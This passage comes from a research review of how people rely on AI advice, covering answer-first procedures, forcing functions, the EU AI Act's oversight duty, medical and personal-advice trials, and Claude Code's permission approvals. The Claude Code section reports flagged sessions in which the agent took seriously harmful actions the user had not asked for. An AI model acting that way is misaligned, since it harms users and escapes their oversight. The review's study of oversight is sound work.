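| Whether they answer first | They write down their own view before seeing the AI's | The AI's verdict is on the screen from the start |
| Whether they can adjust the advice | They can alter a forecast or ask for a new version | They must take it or leave it |
| Whether they can override it | Their own decision counts | The system's decision takes effect by itself |
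| Whether the model may act | An agent waits for permission | The agent carries out its plan unasked |

Control over whether advice appears has little effect on how people use it once they have read it, since requested and unrequested advice had similar effects in the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. The other kinds of control can change what people do with advice they have already seen.

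Having control also differs from feeling in control. A clerk who is allowed to overrule a program but has only ten seconds per case has very little control in practice. Someone who asks a chatbot for six versions of a holiday plan may feel that the plan is their own, even though the model chose nearly everything in it.

### Answering before or after the AI

In a one-step procedure, people see the case and the AI's answer together and decide once. In a two-step procedure, they commit to an answer, see the AI's answer and decide again. The judge-advisor set-up is a two-step procedure, and researchers need it to see who changes their mind. Some researchers also recommend it as a safeguard, because people who have already worked on a problem should be harder to mislead.

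People who see the AI's answer before giving their own may anchor on it and adjust too little, while people who answer first may stick to their own answer because they have committed to it. When the AI is more accurate than the person, answering first does harm if it only makes people more stubborn.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared the two procedures directly. The 298 participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read details of 15 second-year students, including their grades, exams and tuition debt, and predicted whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also predicted each outcome, correctly for 11 students and wrongly for four. About half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction. About half of those in each procedure also saw an explanation that highlighted the three facts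 that best fitted the AI's prediction.

Answering first made people more likely to end up with the AI's wrong answers, with odds about 1.6 times as high as in the one-step procedure. For example, if people in the one-step procedure ended up with the AI's answer in 40% of the cases where it was wrong, people in the two-step procedure would do so in about 51%. Overall agreement with the AI was also slightly higher, but that difference could be due to chance.

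Spillner and colleagues had expected participants who didn't care much about the task to keep their first answer. They suggest instead that people who had spent time on a case were more open to the AI's view. Alternatively, the AI may have confirmed some people's mistakes. The measure of overreliance includes people who had already chosen the AI's wrong answer, so it can't show whether people gave up right answers or became less likely to reconsider wrong ones. The result also comes from only four students, and nobody's career was really at stake, unlike in clinical trials of AI-first and doctor-first work.

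Spillner and colleagues describe earlier studies that favoured the two-step procedure. Veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they answered first. In two other studies, answering first improved joint performance or reduced overreliance, but the one-step groups also received explanations. Explanations can make people accept more advice, so answering first may not account for the whole difference. Joint performance can also improve simply because people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are.

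The procedure had no overall effect on how much people said they trusted the AI, but it changed how explanations affected that trust. The table shows average ratings on a five-point scale.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Person sees the AI's prediction at once | 3.25 | 3.09 |
| Person answers first | 3.20 | 3.34 |

When explanations were given, trust was slightly lower in the one-step procedure and slightly higher in the two-step procedure. Perhaps people who have already formed a view recognise their own reasons in the explanation, which would reassure them whether or not those reasons were good. The differences are only about 0.15 points, but they may help to explain the conflicting findings on whether explanations raise trust.

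Trust ratings had a correlation of only 0.25 with both how often people agreed with the AI and how often they switched to its answer. Participants who said they knew little about the subject trusted the AI less but relied on it about as much as the others. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* found a similarly small correlation, 0.26, between how much people said they relied on an AI and how often they used its explanations. People who used the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less.

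### Making people think before they accept

Answering first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can continue. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt routine judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They tested a delay before the advice appeared, advice that appeared only on request, and a two-step procedure. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did. But Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) note in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

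Besides irritating people, forcing takes effort on right answers as well as wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, and a forced question takes 20 seconds. People then spend about 33 minutes on 100 answers for a chance to catch five errors. If the question helps them catch two, each takes about 17 minutes to catch. That is worthwhile for an error about the dose of a medicine, but not for one about where to have lunch. Forcing can also make people reject good advice. When Bo and colleagues withheld the model's final answer, people made less use of helpful estimates.

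What people have to think about may matter as much as the interruption itself. *First Impressions* (2026) describes earlier research on predicting diabetes, in which combining explanations with guided reflection reduced overreliance and made decisions more accurate. Ghosh and colleagues compared two kinds of question for use with an LLM that shows its plan before doing the work. They had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, such as a missing step, and the corresponding drafts followed those faulty plans.

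One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback mentioned the planted error.

People who had looked for assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who had answered the what-if questions accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was the only statistically significant difference in overreliance. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question reduced overreliance most effectively, but it was not clearly more effective than asking no question.

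A second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for differences between participants, reverses the accuracy ranking of the four groups. In this analysis, the assumptions question cuts the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with no question. People also do better on faulty plans than on sound ones, whereas the unadjusted figures show the opposite. These reversals suggest that the analysis may have treated inaccurate feedback as accurate. If it did, the assumptions question improved accuracy compared with no question, but if the analysis is correct, the question made feedback less accurate.

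The groups reported similar mental effort overall, which suggests that requiring people to answer a short question need not be a burden. Participants considered the what-if questions more helpful, but the people who answered them caught fewer errors than those who looked for assumptions. A company that relied on users' preferences would therefore probably choose the less effective questions.

### Changing the advice

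Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion in a 2015 paper and tested a way to reduce it in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). In forecasting tasks with money at stake, people chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm. They chose the algorithm considerably more often when they could alter its forecasts, even slightly, and they forecast more accurately as a result. The size of the permitted change made little difference. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the algorithm forecast better than they did.

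Having some control seems to have mattered more to them than how much they had. This worked in their favor, because limiting their changes to a forecast also limits the error those changes can add. Suppose an algorithm predicts that a student will score 60 on a test, and a person may change that forecast by at most five points. A bad change adds at most five points to the error, while a person who rejects the algorithm altogether may be off by 20 or 30. Offering limited control could do harm if the algorithm is less accurate than the person, since it might persuade them to keep using it.

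Follow-up prompts to an LLM seem to give users the same kind of control. A user who receives a savings plan can ask for one with less risk, or object that they need the money in two years. Part of control's effect on reliance probably applies here too. Participants in Zheng and colleagues' study accepted more replies after answering questions about their preferences, though those replies also suited them better.

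The limit on how much damage a change could do in Dietvorst's study doesn't apply to chatbots. Dietvorst's participants changed a number themselves and could see exactly what they had changed. When a chatbot's user asks for a change, the model writes a new answer, which may differ in places the user never mentioned. The model may also change good advice to bad in response to a mistaken objection. But a follow-up that supplies a missing fact can improve an answer by much more than five points. LLM users can therefore change more of the advice than Dietvorst's participants could, but they have less control over the result because they can't be sure what their request will do.

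Research on LLMs has not settled how much control such prompts provide. In *User-Centric Design Paradigms for Trust and Control in Human-LLM-Interactions*, Belosevic (2025) surveyed 60 papers and found that it is often unclear how much initiative users keep when they write or revise with a model. The systems usually let people customise surface features, such as tone or parts of a prompt. Few studies examined whether users could override or question the model's underlying assumptions. For example, someone who has adjusted the tone of a savings plan may feel involved without noticing that the plan assumes a steady income.

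### The legal duty to oversee AI

When an AI helps to decide about someone else, such as a job applicant, the law may require that a person can step in. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment, credit and policing. This requirement doesn't cover most conversations with a general chatbot.

Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces, companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

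- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anything unexpected
- remain aware of their own possible automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop the system safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

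None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU rules regulate.

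Of the five powers, Article 14 protects the power to override and the power to stop the system from acting. It doesn't specify whether overseers should form their own view first, or how much time they should have for each case. The awareness requirement is unusual because it requires companies to help people notice a bias in their own thinking. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act focuses on the companies that supply AI and neglects other causes of the bias, such as the system's design and the setting in which people use it. It also finds the requirement hard to enforce. An employer can prove that staff attended a course on automation bias, but attendance hardly shows that they still remember it after reviewing dozens of cases in a day.

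### Whether an overseer improves the decision

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) makes the more basic objection that human oversight policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, which most of the evidence contradicts. He argues that all 41 of the laws, proposals and guidance documents he examined from around the world make this assumption. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

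An agency can evade a ban on purely automated decisions by having someone sign them off. But giving that person real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. In Green's examples, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, while American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial. The judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

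Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse if the oversight doesn't work. Because a human has the final say, an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. When the algorithm then goes wrong, its maker and the agency can blame that human, such as a caseworker who approved one bad recommendation among hundreds.

Not all the evidence is negative. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. A person may also know something the algorithm has no data on, such as why a parent missed an appointment, and an average over all overrides can hide such cases. Many people also object to a machine making decisions about them, however accurate it is, and Green accepts that some decisions call for judgement about individual circumstances.

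Another reply is that newer laws require more than a signature. Article 14, for example, requires that overseers be able to understand the system and interpret its output. Green thinks such requirements are either unlikely to improve decisions or very hard to meet. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the German economic research institute ZEW similarly says that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all, even though people don't always judge an AI's decisions well.

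Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, rather than letting algorithms decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval. This would move some control from the officials who use an algorithm to the people who decide whether they get it. A forum post, *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, recommends institutional oversight for the AI Act.

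Much of Green's evidence predates current LLMs and concerns algorithms that produce a score or a match, but his proposal doesn't depend on those results. An organisation that claims its staff can catch errors can test this by giving them cases with known errors, then counting how many they catch and how many good decisions they make worse.

### Approving what an agent does

Claude Code is an Anthropic agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for permission before it acts. In "auto mode", a separate automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests. This doesn't prove overreliance by itself, because most requests probably concern safe, routine commands.

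In an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

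Letting the testers reject commands that the automated check had approved would also have added almost nothing, because they missed nearly all the dangerous commands that it missed. The check let 116 through, and testers stopped six of them, so requiring both to approve would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user and may have been less careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the agent. It doesn't report how often the automated check blocked safe commands in this test, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless.

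Data from real use show the same pattern but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety monitoring flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so they may also have differed in what they asked Claude to do.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them for a whole task, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan comes up once and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows best, whereas a permission request may be the eightieth of the day and concern a technical command. A rejected plan is not necessarily a bad one, since users may have changed their minds or wanted something added. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study also missed errors in plans, even though the researchers had asked them for feedback.

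Experienced users tend to stop approving actions one at a time. According to The Decoder, reporting on a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of the study. They seem to watch and step in rather than give permission in advance. This takes less effort, but it works only if they notice a problem in time, and it helps little with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a confidential file to the wrong person.

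The study suggests that users still give models less freedom than the models can handle, and it doesn't describe the growth in that freedom as a mistake. Holding an agent back from work it would do well is equivalent to underreliance and wastes the user's time.

Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, but it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment gives little reason to expect tired reviewers to do well, but someone who knows that a particular command matters may do better than a tester who has just approved 50 harmless ones.

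### Deciding in advance what to hand over

Users who turn off permission requests give up control in a different way from users who approve each request without reading it. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) draws on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's distinction between first-order decisions, such as which path to take at a fork, and second-order decisions about how to decide. Second-order strategies include setting a rule and delegating, and following an AI's recommendation is a form of delegating. People often choose such strategies beforehand so that they have less to think about later.

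In June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without asking, and 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some time or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A narrow rule, such as one that lets the agent read files but not delete them, leaves the user in control of the actions that matter. Many of the rules were much broader and let the agent run almost anything.

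Whether people delegate well depends on what they believe about the system. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, the AI's accuracy differed between grammar correction, travel planning and questions about images. Participants delegated more when they believed the AI was more accurate and, to a lesser extent, when they were less confident in themselves.

Participants revised those beliefs in the right direction after seeing the AI succeed or fail, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would require. If the evidence justified moving from 60% to 70%, they moved to about 65%. People who start out too trusting would therefore keep delegating too much for a while, and people who start out too wary would keep doing unnecessary work.

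Beliefs also carried over from one task to the next. If one participant finished a task believing the AI was ten points more accurate than another participant did, they expected it to be three to four points more accurate at the start of the next task. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since doing well at one task is some evidence that a system is well made. But watching an agent correct a hundred commas gives someone very little evidence about whether to let it book flights.

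## What happens to decisions in health, personal life and work

A person can keep full control over a decision, question the advice carefully and still decide no better than they would have alone. The effect of advice is easier to judge in medicine than in most of life, because doctors can agree on a diagnosis and then see how the patient fares. For personal decisions, researchers may have to ask people how they feel afterwards.

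### Members of the public with medical questions

The man with double vision had to decide whether his symptom could wait. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the UK to make similar decisions. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a young man with a severe headache after a night out. For each scenario, participants chose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions behind their choice.

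Three randomly assigned groups each had to consult a different model from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
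| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People without a model | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. People with a chatbot were clearly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, and no better at choosing the level of care. The level of care probably matters more, since someone who goes to hospital without knowing what is wrong will still see a doctor. The models were also much weaker at choosing the level of care, and a person who always copied the model's choice would have been wrong in about 44% of cases.

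Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find where the right answers were lost. The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 66–73% of the time in conversation, depending on the model. The rate therefore fell by roughly 26 percentage points in the models' replies, and by another 34 or more between those replies and people's final answers.

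Users and models both contributed to the earlier loss. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with an incomplete description, and only seven of them added symptoms later. Some asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?" The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

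The later loss arose when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. Conversations mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were relevant. Participants then listed an average of 1.3 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked at random. Part of the drop is due to the scoring, because an answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, and a shorter list is less likely to include one.

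In a trial by Bean, Rocher and colleagues (2026), people who asked an LLM about symptoms chose the wrong level of care just as often as people who used a search engine. In *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, a University of Oxford statement, they warn that asking an LLM about symptoms can be dangerous. That may be true, but the trial better supports the narrower conclusion that these chatbots didn't improve on what people already had. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, with no pain or fear to make them careful, and they could have pasted the whole scenario into the chat, while a real patient has no such text.

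### Would a newer chatbot do better?

The models in the Oxford trial are now old, but one of the researchers argues in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer systems suggest the same problems remain.

The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested a health chatbot that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The chatbot recommended too little care in 52% of the emergencies. But the test used written cases instead of real users, and a reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), attributes part of such failures to how researchers asked the questions.

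Newer models still seem poor at detecting what a user has left out. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5, on conversations in which patients gave details gradually. Even with prompting, the models identified only 33.5% of the points at which they needed more information. They did much better at identifying the need for urgent care (75.8%).

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this problem the "preformulation gap". Most medical tests of models start with a case that somebody has already organised, so they skip the stage at which a worried person works out what to mention. A model could close some of the gap by asking questions. People seem willing to answer them, since *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) found that laypeople valued a model that asked for context first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Zheng and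 colleagues' experiment with smart locks suggests a risk, however, because people who had answered questions accepted more faulty replies.

In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, a survey of 2,460 people, 11.6% said AI advice had led them to put off or cancel care, and 18.9% said it had led them to change a health decision. Students and technology workers made up well over half of the sample, so these shares may not hold for the general public. The survey also can't distinguish a dangerous delay, like the Swiss man's, from skipping an unnecessary appointment.

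### Doctors with an assistant

In an early study, GPT-4 did not clearly improve doctors' diagnoses, even though doctors know which details matter and should leave out fewer of them than the public does when describing a case. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who diagnosed written cases with and without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone did better than the physicians who used it.

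A later trial by Goh and colleagues asked 92 physicians to decide how to manage patients' care. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points, but each case took about two minutes longer. The two trials differed in tasks, information and scoring, so they don't show that AI helps more with treatment than with diagnosis.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve how doctors and AI work together. They adapted GPT-4 to compare its own diagnosis with the doctor's, point out where the two disagreed and comment on both. Seventy American physicians worked on up to six real cases. One group saw the AI's view before answering, while the other answered first and then consulted the AI. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

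The AI-first group scored 85% and the doctor-first group 82%, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The 3-point difference between the AI-first and doctor-first groups could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a difference that was probably not due to chance. This agrees with Spillner and colleagues' finding that answering first is not a reliable safeguard. But the AI alone scored 87% (90% in the paper's summary), so any arrangement that led doctors to accept more of its advice would tend to raise their scores. The trial can't show which order protects doctors better when the AI is wrong.

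The 75% comes from the doctor-first group's first answers, so that group's 7-point gain compares the same doctors before and after a second look at the case. Some might have improved their answers just by rereading it.

Everett and colleagues also found signs in the transcripts that, when doctors worked first, their answers influenced the AI's analysis. The doctors had pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI had instructions to analyse the case independently before considering them. Doctors could avoid this influence by giving the AI only the case at first and adding their own view later.

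### When the advice contains planted errors

In these trials, the AI was usually better than the doctors, so researchers who want to study the effects of bad advice have to introduce errors deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the recommendations in three of the six cases contained deliberate errors.

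| | Error-free advice | Errors in half of the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After adjustment, the errors lowered the reasoning score by 14 points. If the whole loss came from the three faulty cases, the score on those cases fell by about 28 points, so the errors still had a large effect on these physicians despite their training. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether an adviser that is wrong half the time is worse than no adviser.

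*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a remedy in a second trial with planted errors. In this trial, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained serious errors in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other LLMs rated the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others, with a wide range of uncertainty (1.4 to 13.9 points).

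The traffic light may have helped because, unlike a general warning, it could differ between good and bad advice. It may work less well on errors that researchers didn't insert, since the other models may make the same errors and show a green light.

### Which advice dermatologists followed

Studies that plant errors in a model's advice show how much harm bad advice can do, but they make bad advice far more common than it is in ordinary use. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested an assistant, CORA, that made its own mistakes. CORA searches medical guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and cites them in its answers. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer,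 and could change their own answer.

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The study compared their final answers with their own earlier ones, so a second look may again explain part of the gain.

The next table counts the cases in which either the physician or CORA was right at first, but not both.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support CORA |
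|---|---|---|
| CORA right: physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong: physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the danger of a source that seems to support a wrong answer. In 15 of 23 such cases, physicians who had examined the citations gave up their own right answer.

The same counts also show that the physicians' trust in the sources was mostly reasonable. CORA's answer was right in 121 of the 144 cases where a source seemed to support it. Where none did, its answer was still right in 50 of 75 cases, yet physicians rarely switched to it. By resisting, they kept 23 right answers but missed 33 corrections. Over all the cases in the table, physicians missed 61 corrections by rejecting right advice and lost 17 right answers by accepting wrong advice. By this count, underreliance led to more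 wrong answers than overreliance, although exam questions can't show which mistakes would have hurt a patient.

### Personal problems

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large trial that measured whether people followed an AI's personal advice and how they felt later. The researchers, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, recruited a broadly representative sample of 2,302 UK adults in July 2025. Most participants discussed a health, career or relationship problem of their choice with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, while a control group talked to it about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, everyone reported whether they had followed its advice.

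Of those who had discussed a personal problem with GPT-4o, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of the control group, who had received suggestions about hobbies. The control group's rate makes the 75.6% less striking, because it suggests that many people act on a chatbot's suggestions, or say they do, whatever the subject. Nobody verified these reports, and some participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The investment and donation experiments, by contrast, recorded what people did with money.

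For some participants, GPT-4o's instructions included their age and other personal details, their questionnaire answers and what they had written about their problem. This slightly raised the share who reported following its advice, from 73.6% to 77.7%, though the true increase could be anywhere from almost zero to eight percentage points. GPT-4o didn't give these participants noticeably more advice, so the amount of advice doesn't explain the difference. The advice may have suited their circumstances better, or it may only have seemed to. Luettgau and colleagues point out that chatbots that draw on months of conversations could have a larger effect, but their trial didn't test this.

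Instructing the model to be especially safe or to give concrete steps had no clear effect on whether people followed its advice. Among people who stayed on the topic of health, careers or relationships, those who discussed health followed advice most often (73.0%) and those who discussed careers least often (64.8%). People with moderately serious problems were the most likely to follow advice, but 62% of those who rated their problem as very serious still did.

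The researchers also used an LLM to rate how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each piece of advice was. These ratings of the stakes had no clear relation to whether people followed the advice. Luettgau and colleagues find this worrying because people apparently don't become more cautious when more depends on the outcome. But high stakes are a reason to check advice more carefully, and following advice less often is only better if the advice is bad. Someone with chest pain should follow advice to see a doctor because the stakes are high. The trial didn't establish whether people checked the advice elsewhere before acting on it.

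Following the advice also didn't make people measurably better off than chatting about hobbies, as the control group did. The researchers combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and other topics into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than the control group, but at the follow-up the groups no longer differed. By then, participants whose personal details GPT-4o had used scored slightly higher than those it had no personal details about, but no higher than the control group.

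People who followed the advice reported higher well-being than those who didn't. So did people who followed suggestions about a hobby, so the advice itself may not be the cause. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better.

These results don't show that the advice was bad, because well-being is a very indirect measure of a decision. Someone who learned how to ask for a pay rise and got one might sleep no better two weeks later. The control group also talked to a chatbot, so the trial doesn't show how advice from GPT-4o compares with no conversation or with a conversation with a friend. A filter also removed potentially harmful replies, though this affected only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages.

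### Decisions at work

At work, people use advice under time pressure, and a customer or patient often bears the consequences. Unlike the study of Boston Consulting Group's employees, a trial in Kenya followed professionals doing their ordinary jobs and measured both their decisions and what happened afterwards.

The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a trial that Agweyu and colleagues (2026) conducted in 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health. Clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients there, typed their notes into a computer as usual. For half of them, GPT-4o checked the notes in the background and pointed out possible problems. The trial included 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients, according to the medical news site ReachMD.

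This arrangement avoids several of the difficulties in other trials. The clinician doesn't have to choose when to consult the AI or write a question for it, but still makes the decision. One clinician told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a child's heart condition that she would have missed "on any other day".

The tool improved the clinicians' decisions and notes, and spending on antibiotics was lower. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits to Penda's clinics, also found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI and Penda Health carried out that study together, so both had an interest in the result.

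The patients didn't clearly benefit in the short term. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI support and 2.0% of the others, ReachMD reports, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit such clinics recover anyway, so a benefit is hard to detect. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only around 100 treatment failures, and preventing a tenth of them would have changed the count by about ten. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest benefit would take more than 100,000 patients. It is therefore unclear whether better decisions led to better health, but the trial is good evidence that an LLM can improve professional decisions outside a laboratory.

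### Better than either alone?

Most of these studies compare people's decisions with and without AI. A harder test is whether people with AI also do better than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined 106 experiments from many fields that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to the summary in *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, people with AI did better than people alone in 85% of the studies, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations. This shortfall was greatest in decision-making tasks.

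Newer research on doctors has found similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues in which clinicians with LLMs outperformed clinicians alone on several diagnostic measures, though the effects varied widely and many of the studies were at risk of bias. This updates only the easier comparison, between clinicians with and without LLMs. The next table gives both comparisons for two of the studies above.

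| | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75% | 82% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure follows from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. In their study, a physician who always chose correctly between the two answers would have scored 94%, so the physicians knew things that CORA got wrong. But they rejected 61 of its right answers while catching 31 of its wrong ones.

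*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, updated 2026) found similar unused potential with a much stronger model. In the study, 101 American physicians wrote treatment plans for cases that doctors had originally sent to specialists for advice. Each physician handled six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available and two with any resource they liked. The plans were better when AI was available, but still scored below those that leading models wrote alone.

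Judging by the transcripts, this may be because physicians who used GPT-5.4 sent it fewer than two messages per case on average and left many of its appropriate recommendations out of their plans. If they had added all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both GPT-5.4's and the ones they actually wrote. The scoring exaggerated the gap somewhat because it counted any unstated step as missing. A doctor may take for granted that a patient should come back if symptoms get worse, whereas a model usually writes it down.

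### As the models improve

If a future version of CORA made half as many errors, and physicians still switched or kept their answers at the same rates, CORA alone would be right about 94% of the time and the physicians about 86%. As in the 100-case example, the physicians would do better than before but fall further behind CORA, by 8 points instead of 5.

The harm from wrong advice would shrink at the same time. In the Pakistani trial, a faulty recommendation lowered the score on the affected case by roughly 28 points. If an adviser made such an error in one case in 20 instead of one in two, the average loss would be about 1.4 points, well below the 10 points that AI-first work gained in Everett and colleagues' trial. The comparison is rough because these figures come from different doctors and cases, and the average understates the effect on patients whose cases involve faulty advice.

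The remaining errors may also be harder to notice. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions. A doctor reading the advice can object to a wrong drug but may not notice that a test is missing. Having no plan at all would have been worse than using any of the systems, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. That comparison matters most to people who can't easily see a specialist.

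More accurate models would remove only part of the loss for members of the public. The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study pasted complete cases into the chat, while many participants in Bean and colleagues' study left out symptoms. Even a model that never erred on complete descriptions would still have to detect when a description was incomplete. People would then have to find the part of the reply that mattered, which would be easier if it opened with "go to hospital now" than with a list of possible causes.
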